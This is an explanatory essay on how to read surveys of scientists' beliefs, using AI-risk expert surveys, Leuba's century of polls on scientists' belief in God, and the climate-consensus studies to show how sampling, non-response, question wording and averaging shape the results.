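# How to interpret surveys of scientists' beliefs, from polls on God to polls on AI risk

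## What a survey of scientists can measure and where errors enter

Pollsters have asked scientists about the existence of God, the causes of climate change and, since at least 2009, the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Readers cite the results as a description of opinion within a profession, and often also as a clue to what is true. The surveys directly provide only the description. Any further conclusion depends on who answered, how they understood the question, and whether their training helps them answer it.

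AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports the results of the latest round, which took place in December 2024. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 1,489 respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Of these, 51% put it at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

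About half of these 1,489 people gave the risk at least a 10% chance, assuming they understood the question and entered what they meant. To conclude that half of all AI researchers think so, one also needs an argument about how the people who left nearly 18,000 invitations unanswered, and the researchers who were never invited, would have answered. To conclude that the danger really is around 10%, one needs grounds for thinking that AI researchers can foresee such things, which even a perfect census of the profession would not provide.

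In September 2026, the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. That is one person's estimate, and the general ESPAI question had no time limit and counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so his figure and the survey's 10% do not confirm each other.

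### From the field to the data file

The target population is the whole group that surveyors want to describe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the target population of a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues was 6,323 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and that 327 of them took part.

Surveyors can write only to people they can list, and that list is called the sampling frame. For the latest ESPAI round, it consisted of authors who had published in 2023 at any of six AI venues. A frame can miss people in the target population. According to Portfolio, the survey team warned that researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at such venues. A frame can also include people outside the target population.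 In the 2024 round, 2,052 people replied, and the team kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake.

The response rate is the share of the people invited who answered. Calculating it requires deciding whom to count as invited and whom to count as having answered. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, and messages to 1,607 of them bounced or failed. It divided the 2,778 people who answered at least one question by the 18,459 working addresses and got 15%. Dividing by all the addresses would have given 14%. The response rate for the 2024 round was about 10%.

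Unit non-response occurs when invited people do not take the survey at all. It distorts the result only if they would have answered differently from those who did. A commenter, "lilly", under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, may never have opened the survey, and would have given different answers if they had.

The replies alone leave a lot of room for such an effect. In the 2024 round, roughly 760 people gave an answer of 10% or more and 730 gave a lower one, from a list of 19,874 addresses. If nothing were known about the rest, the share of the whole list who would answer 10% or more could be anywhere between 4% and 96%. Nobody believes either extreme, but narrowing the range takes evidence about the people who didn't reply. A bigger sample reduces the random error that comes from happening to reach one set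 of people rather than another, but it doesn't reduce bias in who chooses to reply.

A bigger sample can narrow a survey's confidence interval even when respondents agree no more than before. The 2023 forecasts for human-level AI had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 forecasts, and Grace and colleagues point out that this was because more people responded, not because their predictions had converged.

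Item non-response occurs when respondents skip a particular question that they saw. It was small in the 2023 round. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most-skipped question, about how many years it would take until the job of AI researcher could be automated, was answered by 90%. Many results rest on only a few hundred answers because the team showed most questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents so as to fit more questions in. Some readers had supposed that people skipped questions in large numbers. Using random subsets makes estimates of the respondents' views noisier but doesn't bias them.

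Some surveys have no proper sampling frame. They use a convenience sample, which consists of respondents who were easy to reach or who volunteered, with no known chance of selection. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) grew out of a questionnaire for mathematics graduate students at MIT in September 2026, which the organisers followed with a second one for a larger audience. The paper acknowledges that the organisers' biases might have affected everything from the design of the questions to the choice of groups they contacted. The results can still show what worries young mathematicians have, but they are a poor guide to how common those worries are.

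The last problem is measurement error, the gap between what respondents think and what ends up in the data. It can arise when people answer. In the 2023 ESPAI, a random half of respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability that machines could outdo humans at every task, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues found that the probability reached 50% in 17 years in one format and 34 in the other. Because respondents were assigned at random, the difference probably came from the format of the question.

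Sorting free-text answers into categories can also introduce errors. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) draws on 280 responses from software-engineering researchers, but a single AI model categorized the free-text answers, so the paper uses them only as illustrations and does not estimate how common the views are.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody keeps a complete register of scientists, let alone of AI researchers, as governments do for voters and licensing boards do for physicians. Surveyors therefore use partial lists, such as those of published authors, society members or conference attendees, and each list favours some kinds of scientist over others. For example, an engineer who builds AI systems at a company and publishes nothing will not appear on a list of authors.

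The word "expert" is little help in deciding whom to survey. In June 2026 a group at MIT published a study of AI risks by 272 experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries, including two people who worked for an Australian bank. Two months earlier, Chivers (2026) reported in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* on a survey whose experts were tech workers, economists and professional forecasters. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees "experts expect" in two headlines has no reason to assume that both surveys asked the same kinds of people.

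Even with better lists, a survey can reach people who know their field thoroughly but have no special competence on the question they are asked. Grace and colleagues say their own respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape the technology. AI Impacts reports that when respondents were asked in 2023 how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs.

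It is not obvious who would be better placed to answer. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts a meeting, some years ago, between academic AI researchers and futurists. One of the futurists opened a conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of progress driven by AI itself, would happen. The futurists had thought about the question, but they reasoned from very abstract frameworks. The academics, who knew the machines, disliked such speculation because earlier overpromising had given their field a bad name.

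The MIT group had panelists rate the severity and likelihood only of risks in which they had expertise. It used the Delphi method, in which panelists give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after seeing their peers' reasoning. On a separate question, everyone could pick three top concerns from all 24 risks, and the order partly changed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. It suggests that risks outside a person's own expertise may be more salient to them, or that people weigh things the severity scale does not capture. But restricting questions to specialists can also bias the results, because people who choose to study a danger may be the ones who already thought it serious.

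### Median and mean

Suppose five scientists give the probability of some disaster as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 19.2%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried scientist lowers their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean falls to 7.2% but the median stays at 5%.

Answers about extreme risks are usually lopsided, with many small numbers and a tail of large ones. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction-or-disempowerment question in the 2024 ESPAI round was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Neither is the "correct" average. The median is the middle respondent's estimate, however extreme the others are, while the mean also reflects the size of a minority's very high estimates. A writer could pick the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them, so a careful account gives both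 and describes the spread.

When people answer in round numbers, the median can jump even if only a few people in a hundred change their answers. Between 2023 and 2024, the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of respondents giving 10% or more, pooled over three wordings of the question, rose only from roughly 47% to 51%. Hardly anyone gives an answer between 5% and 10%, such as 7%, so the median jumps from one to the other once the share at 10% or above passes one half.

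A median can also be misread as an opinion that researchers share. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines after the 2023 round as variations on one theme, that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median in the invented group above is also 5%, but only one scientist out of five gives that estimate.

### Sociology, consensus, forecast

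People put surveys of scientists to three uses, and a survey may be good enough for one of them and useless for another.

A survey read as sociology describes which opinions a field's members hold, how widely those opinions differ and how they change. Its accuracy depends on the sampling frame, non-response and measurement, not on whether the opinions are true. How much these matter depends on the claim. AI Impacts notes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Several hundred researchers who put the risk at 10% or more refute that, whatever the non-responding majority thinks. The claim that half the field puts it at 10% or more is much harder to support, because it depends on what the non-respondents think.

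Comparing surveys is harder still. In the 2024 round, 34% of respondents said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose a slower one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted over two eventful years, but the percentages alone cannot show this, because a different question and a different set of respondents could produce the same gap.

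Readers can also easily mistake an answer about one attitude for evidence of another. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. That does not contradict ESPAI, because a person can think a catastrophe 10% likely and still be more troubled, day to day, by something else.

The second use is to treat agreement among scientists as evidence. Their agreement gives an outsider good reason to accept a conclusion, provided they know the subject and reached the conclusion with some independence. On AI risk, experts mostly do not agree, and calculating a median from their scattered answers does not show a consensus. In the MIT study, the most popular concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was among the top three for only 26.8% of the experts.

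The independence of answers is harder to judge from the outside. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case, reporting answers to the ESPAI question from 241 language models from 33 developers. According to the paper, these answers are not independent judgments, since they probably echo the training data, including published expert polls. They may therefore add very little to those polls. Human researchers are much more independent than that, but they read the same papers and news, and the 2023 round came a few months after two widely publicised open letters on AI safety. It is not a mistake to be persuaded by a good argument, but when several respondents are persuaded by the same one, counting their answers separately overstates the number of independent judgments.

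The third use of a survey is as a forecast, which should be judged by its accuracy. AI Impacts sees little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and judged that AI experts had expected too little. The experts still did better than superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. This is a reason to listen to AI researchers about how fast AI will progress over a year or two. Whether their skill extends to estimating the chance of human extinction is an open question, and forecasts of extinction can't be scored in time to help answer it.

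## A century of polls on whether scientists believe in God

The longest-running series of polls of scientists is about belief in God. It began in 1914, and researchers repeated its question almost word for word in 1933, 1996 and 1998. Other pollsters have used different questions. The reported share of believers ranges from under 5% to 51%, and much of that spread comes from which scientists the pollsters asked and how they defined God.

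### Leuba's survey of 1914

James Leuba, a psychologist at Bryn Mawr College, wanted to know how many American scientists held two central beliefs of the Christian churches, that God answers prayers and that people live on after death. He drew his sample from the 1910 edition of *American Men of Science*, a directory in which James McKeen Cattell listed about 5,500 people. Cattell had starred roughly 1,000 of them as the most distinguished, on the advice of ten leading scientists in each of twelve sciences. Leuba used the stars to compare "greater" scientists with "lesser" ones.

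He drew 1,000 names in two divisions of 500, each with 200 starred and 300 unstarred scientists. He took every fifth starred name in the book and chose the unstarred names by rules such as taking the first one on every other page. In *The Conflict Between Religion and Science* (2003), the religion scholar C. Mackenzie Brown remarks that such rules would hardly count as random today. Still, a person's position on a page has no obvious connection with their faith.

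Recipients could answer anonymously, and Leuba did not tell them that he was comparing ranks. He made the questionnaires for the two ranks slightly different in size so that he could sort the replies. In one division he also varied the printing to tell physical scientists from biologists.

Each recipient marked the statements that were true for them. The first statement in the first division affirmed belief in a God "in intellectual and affective communication with man". Leuba explained that he meant "a God to whom one may pray in the expectation of receiving an answer", and that he did not count the psychological effect of praying as an answer. The second statement denied belief in such a God, and the third read "I am an agnostic".

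A little over 75% of the scientists returned a completed form. Almost 10% never replied, and 14.7% of the forms came back blank, 22 of them because the addressee had died. Some scientists explained why they had marked nothing. One wrote that he attended only to matters that could be proved, and another called himself a Presbyterian by heredity who could not accept many things but did not want to leave the beliefs of his fathers. Leuba judged from such comments that the missing answers would have added more unbelievers than believers.

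Some respondents signed their names without being asked, and in every group Leuba polled, those who signed were more likely to be believers. Among historians, whom he surveyed separately, 66.7% of those who signed believed in God, compared with 38.9% of those who did not sign. Many people in 1914 seem to have preferred not to put their names to unbelief. If some also hid it on anonymous forms, part of any later fall in reported belief could reflect greater candour.

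Of the scientists who answered, 41.8% believed in the God that Leuba had described, and 41.5% said they did not. The rest were agnostic or in doubt. Brown sets out the share of believers by division and by rank:

| | Lesser scientists | Greater scientists | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 51.0% | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Second division | 45.5% | 27.7% | 38.4% |
| Both divisions | 48.2% | 31.6% | 41.8% |

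### Two questionnaires, two results

Belief was 6.8 percentage points lower in the second division, which received a revised questionnaire. Leuba had dropped the phrase about intellectual and affective communication. He now defined an answer to prayer as "more than" the psychological effect of praying, wording he thought was clearer. He also replaced "I am an agnostic" with "I have no definite belief regarding this question".

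The two divisions were drawn from the same directory by nearly the same rules, so comparing them is a rough test of the wording's effect. If about 375 people answered in each, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one of every 17 surveys. Brown also considers the differences borderline statistically significant.

Surprisingly, the first form produced more believers, even though it required belief in a God in intellectual and emotional communication with man. If the wording caused the gap, the third statement is the more likely reason. A scientist with a vague, inherited faith might have been unwilling to call himself an agnostic but ready to admit that he had no definite belief. Leuba had also mistakenly included a few psychologists, sociologists and educators in the first division. They probably lowered its figure, since in his separate polls of psychologists and sociology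 professors, only about 24% of each group believed in God.

The evidence that wording affected answers is stronger for the question on life after death. Among the lesser scientists, belief in immortality was 13.7 points lower in the second division, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 200 surveys. The revised form specified that the person continued "in another world", and it offered the same softer way of expressing doubt. Leuba expected the new definition to change few answers, if any.

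Even so, the difference between greater and lesser scientists was similar in both divisions, at 15.3 points in the first and 17.8 in the second, so it did not depend on which form they received.

### The repeats of 1933, 1996 and 1998

Leuba repeated the survey in 1933, by his own account in the same way, and more than 75% of the scientists again replied. Belief in God had fallen from 34.8% to 17% among the greater physical scientists and from 16.9% to 12% among the greater biologists. It had also fallen among the lesser scientists, from 49.7% to 43% for physical scientists and from 39.1% to 31% for biologists. This is the cleanest comparison in the series, although some of the groups were tiny, and the 16.9% of greater biologists who believed in 1914 were only about ten people.

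Six decades later, in 1996, Edward Larson, a historian of science then at the University of Georgia, and the writer Larry Witham polled 1,000 scientists drawn at random from the successor to Cattell's directory. They found that 39.3% believed in God, compared with Leuba's 41.8%, and concluded that traditional belief had changed little. Belief in immortality had dropped much further, from 50.6% to 38%.

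The new survey differed slightly from Leuba's, although *The Sciences and Faith*, a 1997 editorial in the Christian Science Monitor, described it as an exact duplicate. Eugenie Scott of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) reprinted the questions. The first statement combined the phrase about intellectual and affective communication from Leuba's first form with the definition of an answer from his second, and the third statement also came from the second form, so neither of Leuba's divisions is a perfect baseline. Belief had fallen by 2.5 points by 1996 compared with both divisions together, but had risen by 0.9 points compared with the second alone. Both differences are too small to show a real change in belief.

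The mix of disciplines had changed as well. Larson and Witham reported that they had followed Leuba's proportions, which they gave as half biologists, a quarter mathematicians, and a quarter physicists and astronomers. Brown reconstructed Leuba's lists from the 1910 directory, applying Leuba's selection rules as far as they are clear, and noted each person's field. Chemists are the largest group in these lists, and astronomers make up less than 5%. The lists also include engineers and geologists, whom Larson and Witham do not mention. Leuba's own chart implies that biologists made up about 35% of his sample.

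In 1996, 44.6% of the mathematicians surveyed believed in God, but only 22.1% of the physicists and astronomers did. Replacing mathematicians with physicists and astronomers in a tenth of the sample would change the total by more than 2 points, about as much as the whole reported change since 1914. The profession had also taken in many more women, who according to Brown are somewhat more likely than men to be believers. The 1996 survey does show that a large minority of American scientists believed in a God who answers prayers, but not whether that minority had grown or shrunk by a few points.

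The comparison is even weaker for eminent scientists. The directory no longer starred anyone, so in 1998 Larson and Witham turned to the National Academy of Sciences, an honorary body that elects its own members. They wrote to 517 members in the biological and physical sciences, and slightly more than half replied. Of those who replied, 7.0% believed in God, or about 18 people. The rate was 14.3% among mathematicians, 7.5% among physicists and astronomers, and 5.5% among biologists.

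Larson and Witham put this result at the end of a series for eminent scientists: 27.7% in 1914, 15% in 1933 and 7% in 1998. The 1914 figure covers only Leuba's second division. The figure for both divisions is 31.6%, so the choice of baseline made the decline look smaller. That choice has some justification, because Leuba had separated physical scientists from biologists only in the second division and used that division for his own comparison with 1933. Brown could not find the source of the 15% and guesses that it is an average of Leuba's figures for the two fields. Graffin and Provine (2007), in *Evolution, Religion and Free Will*, give 13% for 1933 and 10% for 1998.

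A more serious difficulty is that academicians are a much more select group than the starred scientists, who made up nearly a fifth of Cattell's directory. In 1914, the rate of belief was 17 points lower among starred scientists than among unstarred ones. It might well be lower still among academicians, even if belief at each rank had not changed since Leuba's survey. The two surveys therefore cannot show how much of the fall from 15% to 7% came from the passage of time and how much from the difference in rank.

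The 1998 letter in *Nature* reported near universal rejection of the transcendent. *Scientists reject God* (Chadwick, 1998), a post to a mailing list on science and Christianity, quotes the letter's figures for outright disbelief in God, which were 65.2% among the Academy's biologists and 79.0% among its physical scientists. Nearly 30% of the biologists neither believed nor disbelieved, so "rejection" describes them poorly.

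Bruce Alberts, then the Academy's president, had said that many of its outstanding members, including many biologists, were very religious. Larson and Witham replied in the letter that their survey suggested otherwise. The survey does show that such members were a small minority, but a small share of a large academy can still be many people.

### Why the eminent believed less

Leuba's gap between ranks is far larger than chance would produce in a survey with some 750 answers. He also found it in every other profession he polled, which makes it one of the firmest results in this literature. Its meaning is less clear, because having a star in a directory is also associated with age, field, kind of work, and the good opinion of the people who award the stars.

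Leuba thought eminent scientists believed less mainly because they were intellectually independent. In his view, their resistance to tradition and social pressure mattered more than their greater knowledge. If so, belief should also be lower in other groups that rely less on tradition, and Leuba pointed to college students. Their belief fell as they advanced through college, and 82% of the women but only 56% of the men believed in a personal God, a difference he attributed to women's greater reluctance to break with their social circle. But he inferred independence from the same facts it was supposed to explain. One of his results also counts against the theory. Independent people should be more willing to sign their names to an unpopular opinion, but eminent disbelievers were no more willing to do so than less eminent ones.

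W. W. Fenn, a Harvard theologian who reviewed Leuba's book in 1917, argued that absorption in one field crowds out interest in everything else, so eminent people may lose a sense of realities their work does not touch. If that were the main cause, eminence should bring indifference and doubt more than firm denial. Among Leuba's historians, both doubt and denial were more common in the eminent group. Of the greater historians, 50% denied God and 17% were in doubt, compared with 34% and about 3% of the lesser ones. Brown objects that narrowness cannot explain why students lost their faith at college, which broadened their interests. That is a fair point about the students, but Fenn could reply that eminent people lost belief for a different reason.

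Brown's reconstruction suggests a simpler explanation for the gap between greater and lesser scientists, which is that the two groups worked in different fields. Engineers made up 11 to 14% of the lesser scientists and less than 2% of the greater ones, and agricultural and medical scientists were also scarcer among the greater. Larson and Witham proposed in 1999 that applied scientists resemble the general public in their beliefs, that other scientists are much less likely to believe, and that the elite are unbelievers. Engineering courses may give students little occasion to question what they learned at home. If differences in field explain the gap, it should shrink among scientists who do the same kind of work and vanish in professions that have no applied branch.

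By Brown's counts, applied scientists were roughly a quarter of the lesser group and 7% of the greater. Suppose that 80% of them believed in God, and that the remaining scientists believed at the same rate whatever their rank. The difference in composition would then explain about 8 of the 17 points between the groups. For it to explain all 17, more than 100% of the applied scientists would have had to believe. If, as Brown suspects, many of the chemists were really chemical engineers, it could explain somewhat more of the gap. But the historians included no engineers, and their gap was even wider, with 63% of the lesser historians and 33% of the greater believing in God.

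Brown also notes that biologists, who believed less often than physical scientists, made up a larger share of the eminent scientists. This explains very little of the gap in belief. In the division for which Leuba recorded occupations, the biologists' share was only 6.5 points higher among the eminent, which would account for about one point of the gap. Within each field, the eminent scientists also believed less often than the lesser ones.

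The last explanation is that the people who confer eminence may favour those who share their outlook, even if they give no thought to religion. Cattell's judges came from twelve basic sciences, apparently with no engineers among them, and academicians elect new members themselves. Mooney (2010), in *Ecklund vs Larson & Witham on Religion Among Elite Scientists*, raises the possibility that something about reaching the Academy selects for atheists. If the electors' preferences explain the gap, it should be smaller among scientists chosen by citation counts than among those elected by peers, and it should change with the electors' beliefs. None of these polls compared the two methods.

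Age may also play a part. The Pew Research Center found in 2009 that younger scientists were more likely to believe. Big Think reports that about two thirds of those aged 18 to 34 believed in God or a higher power, compared with 46% of those aged 65 or over. Because academicians tend to be old, this pattern might help explain the 1998 result, but it can't be reliably applied to 1914, when the older generation had grown up in a different society.

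These causes can all operate at once, and the surveys do not measure them separately. The polls show that scientists rated highly by their peers were less likely to believe in God, which could be true for reasons that have no bearing on whether God exists. They do not support Leuba's conclusion that disbelief rose in direct proportion to the abilities that make for success in science. Nor do they support the further claim, made by readers then and since, that the ablest scientists' beliefs are the best informed. Anyone who polls eminent AI researchers about the future has the same problem, because high rank does not establish competence.

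Unbelief was not limited to scientists. In 1935 Leuba polled people listed in *Who's Who in America* and found that 64% of the bankers but only 32% of the writers believed in God. The writers were about as sceptical as the lesser biologists of 1933, though training in biology could not explain their scepticism.

### What counted as God

In the NCSE article that reprinted the questions, Scott argued that Leuba's first statement combines several beliefs. To agree with it, a person has to accept that God communicates with people, that the communication is both intellectual and "effective", and that God answers prayers. Someone who believes in a God who watches over humanity but does not grant requests has to reject it. The second statement, "I do not believe in a God as defined above", then groups that person with atheists. Scott also criticized the third option, having no definite belief, because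 a person who never thinks about religion might choose it, while a convinced atheist, who does have a definite belief, might not.

Scott also wondered what "effective" communication could mean and whether the word had changed its meaning since 1914, but Leuba had written "affective", meaning emotional. This mistake doesn't affect her main objection. She also suspected that modern scientists, who have taken many tests and surveys, are warier than those of 1914 of agreeing to a statement with several parts. If she is right, reported belief would fall over time even if neither the wording nor scientists' religious beliefs changed.

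Leuba had heard the first objection from his own respondents. One physical scientist wrote that he certainly believed in God but certainly did not believe in a God who upsets natural law at the request of prayer, and he marked nothing. Six others held much the same view but marked belief. Leuba also tried the questionnaire on philosophers, rewrote it when they protested, and then gave up surveying them because the same mark meant different things to different people.

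Leuba defended the question on the grounds that he wanted to count only those who accepted the God whom Christians address in their prayers and hymns, not everyone with a spiritual view of the world. He thought that respondents who refused to answer because they believed in something else were being illogical. In Leuba (1934), his article on the second survey, he regretted that he could not say how many of those who disbelieved in the God of the churches still opposed materialism. He had kept the form short to make it easy to answer. Improving his definition in the later surveys would have broken the comparison with 1914, which was a further reason to keep it.

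The question is defensible if reports of the results stick to what it asked. It is accurate to say that "seven per cent of the academicians who replied believe in a God who answers prayers", but not that "ninety-three per cent are atheists". "Leading scientists reject God" goes beyond the first statement towards the second.

Another survey by Larson and Witham helps show how many believers Leuba's definition leaves out. It put questions from the Gallup polling company to scientists from the general directory, and about 40% chose the statement that humans evolved over millions of years while God guided the process. That is nearly the same as the 39.3% who affirmed Leuba's God in the 1996 poll of scientists from the same directory. The same people may not have said yes to both questions, but the similar totals make it hard to argue that Leuba's wording concealed a large number of believers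 in that population. Scott cited the 40% as evidence that far more scientists believe in an active God than the Academy figures suggest, but most of the gap between 40% and the Academy's 7% must come from the difference in who was asked.

The definition of God may matter more among eminent scientists. Gregory Graffin and William Provine sent a questionnaire to 271 evolutionary scientists in 28 national academies around the world, and 149 of them (55%) answered. They replaced Leuba's three statements with a triangle that had theism, deism and naturalism at its corners, and asked each scientist to choose the point closest to their view. Theism here means belief in a personal God, and deism means belief in a God who created the universe but does not intervene in it.

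Graffin and Provine report that 78% of respondents placed themselves in the corner for pure naturalism. Seven people, or 4.7%, leaned towards theism to some degree. Another 21 called themselves believers in God but leaned towards deism. If the survey had asked only about a personal God, it would have counted 7 believers instead of 28 (19% of respondents). This fits scientists' chief complaint about the earlier polls, that they counted only belief in a personal God. Unbelievers were still a large majority, so a broader definition would have changed the number in the 1998 letter considerably without reversing its conclusion.

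The same questionnaire shows that eminence in one field may add little weight to a person's opinions outside it. Of these evolutionists, 79% said that humans have free will. Based on the respondents' comments, Graffin and Provine thought that most had equated free will with making choices and had considered the question hardly more than students in an introductory course. Provine was not a neutral judge, since he had thought about free will for almost 40 years and rejected the respondents' view. But if the assessment is even partly right, the 79% measures how distinguished biologists use an everyday phrase, and philosophers would learn little from it.

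### Less select scientists, broader questions

In May and June 2009, the Pew Research Center polled members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the world's largest general scientific society. Christian Today's *Survey* reports more than 2,500 respondents. According to Pew's *Scientists and Belief* (2009), 33% believed in God, 18% believed in a universal spirit or higher power, and 41% believed in neither. Among the American public three years earlier, the figures were 83%, 12% and 4%.

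About a third of these scientists are believers if only those who chose "God" are counted, and about half are if those who chose "higher power" are included. The question did not require belief in a God who answers prayers, yet the 33% who chose "God" is lower than the 39.3% who accepted Leuba's stricter definition in 1996. Some people who would have agreed with Leuba's statement may have preferred "higher power" when it was offered, or the two groups of scientists may have differed. Pew Research Center warns that members of the society may not represent all American scientists. It also found that chemists were the most likely to believe, at 41%. Chemists were the largest discipline in Leuba's sample but do not appear in Larson and Witham's description of their sample.

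The sociologist Elaine Ecklund surveyed natural and social scientists at elite universities in the 2000s. Mooney reports that she found 36% believed in God, five times the share in the Academy. He lists several possible reasons for the gap: the surveys were ten years apart and asked different questions, Academy members are older, Ecklund included social scientists, and atheists may be more likely to reach the Academy.

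The inclusion of social scientists is unlikely to explain Ecklund's higher figure. In 1914, sociologists and psychologists believed in God much less often than physical scientists did, and if that was still so, including them would have lowered her figure. Belief among leading scientists is also unlikely to have grown fivefold in ten years. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the wording of the questions, the ages of the respondents and how they were selected. Posts at top universities are far more common than election to the Academy, so Ecklund's respondents may be less eminent, and Leuba found that belief was more common among less eminent scientists.

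Ecklund also reported that 50% of her scientists were religious. According to Mooney, the gap between that figure and the 36% who believed in God seems to come from people who claim a religious identity without believing in God, many of them Jewish. A sociologist of religion has good reason to count such people as religious, but the 50% does not measure belief in God. Anyone who reports that half of elite scientists are religious should add that over a quarter of that half do not believe in God.

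### Still keeping the faith, still rejecting God

Larson and Witham published the 1996 survey in *Nature* under the title "Scientists Are Still Keeping the Faith". Fifteen months later, *Nature* printed their letter on the Academy, "Leading Scientists Still Reject God". Both titles can be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because they describe different groups of scientists.

Either title would have fit the first survey, in which about 40% of respondents believed in God and 60% did not. The article with "keeping the faith" in its title also said that most scientists had no use for God or an afterlife. The title was about whether belief had fallen since 1914, while the remark was about how common it was.

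Newspapers and magazines emphasized the findings that suited them. The Los Angeles Times' *Science Hasn't Reduced Religiosity, Study Says* led with the lack of change and reported that Leuba's prediction of growing disbelief had been wrong. The editorial in The Christian Science Monitor took the constant 40% as a sign that faith is compatible with the search for truth, though it noted that this was far below the 93% for all Americans. A humanist journal announced that scientists do not believe. In an article from the University of Georgia, Larson complained about the spin and asked whether the glass was half empty or half full.

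Reactions to the polls depended a good deal on what readers expected. In Leuba's time many Americans assumed that scientists were believers, and the politician William Jennings Bryan used the figures to warn parents about the influence of atheist professors. Lane (1917), in *Belief Of Scientific Men In God And Immortality*, noted that people as different as a cardinal, a mayor and a travelling evangelist were already citing Leuba as an authority. By the 1990s the assumption had reversed. Beliefnet (1999) observed that the percentages, which had once caused a stir because they showed so much disbelief, might now surprise people with how much belief they showed.

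The 2009 Pew poll was also reported in conflicting ways, this time from a single set of answers. *One-third of scientists believe in God* (Banks, 2009) began with "only a third". David Masci, who had written Pew's own account of the results, included believers in a higher power to get a majority. His *Faith strong among scientists* (2010) argued that evolutionary theory had not destroyed the scientific community's religious faith. Both articles gave the full figures, so readers who went past the headline could see the basis for the other interpretation.

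The biochemist Fazale Rana told a reporter quoted in Christian Today that if science and religion were incompatible, it would be impossible for 30 to 40% of scientists to acknowledge a God or higher power. Like Leuba, he treats the number of believing scientists as evidence about belief itself, but he argues in the opposite direction. The number does establish that many people both do science and believe in God. However, people can hold conflicting views, and a poll that asks only what scientists believe does not show whether they have reconciled science and religion or keep them apart.

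## Counting papers and signatures: the climate consensus studies

Scientists rarely mention belief in God in their papers, so pollsters have to ask them about it. But scientists do take positions on whether humans are warming the climate, both in papers and in public statements. Researchers have therefore measured opinion by rating the abstracts of papers and sorting the signatories of open letters, as well as by sending out questionnaires. Three of these studies produced the famous figure of about 97%, but each counted something different.

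### Asking Earth scientists

For a study published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, then at the University of Illinois at Chicago, sent a two-minute questionnaire to 10,257 Earth scientists at universities and government research centres. About 31%, or 3,146 people, completed it. When asked whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures", 82% said yes.

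The 97% describes a much smaller group. Only about 5% of the respondents were climate scientists. Doran and Zimmerman picked out the 79 who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Of these, 77 answered the question about human activity and 75 said yes, which is 97.4%. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* correctly attributes the figure to actively publishing climate scientists, but few readers would guess that it rests on 77 people. If they were a random sample of such specialists, the true share would probably lie between 91% and 99%. The small number is a good reason to distrust the decimal place, but not the claim that a large majority agreed.

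The question was also easy to agree with, because a scientist who thought humans had caused a third of the warming could call that significant. Stenhouse and colleagues later showed how much the threshold matters in a survey of the American Meteorological Society. Among members who specialised in climate and published mostly on it, 78% said the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-made, and another 10% said human and natural causes had contributed equally. When the team included answers to a follow-up question put to some of the undecided, 93% thought humans had contributed at all.

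Doran helped repeat his survey in 2019 with a stricter question. In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) asked 10,929 geoscientists whether the Earth was getting warmer mostly because of human activity, and received 2,780 responses. Of those who answered, 91% agreed. The team also checked the publication records of people who called themselves climate experts and confirmed 153 of them, all but two of whom (98.7%) agreed. An LSU press release, *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, reports an overall rise of roughly 11 percentage points since 2009, from 80%, but the rise is 9 points when measured from the 82% in the original report. Either figure probably understates the change because the new question was stricter.

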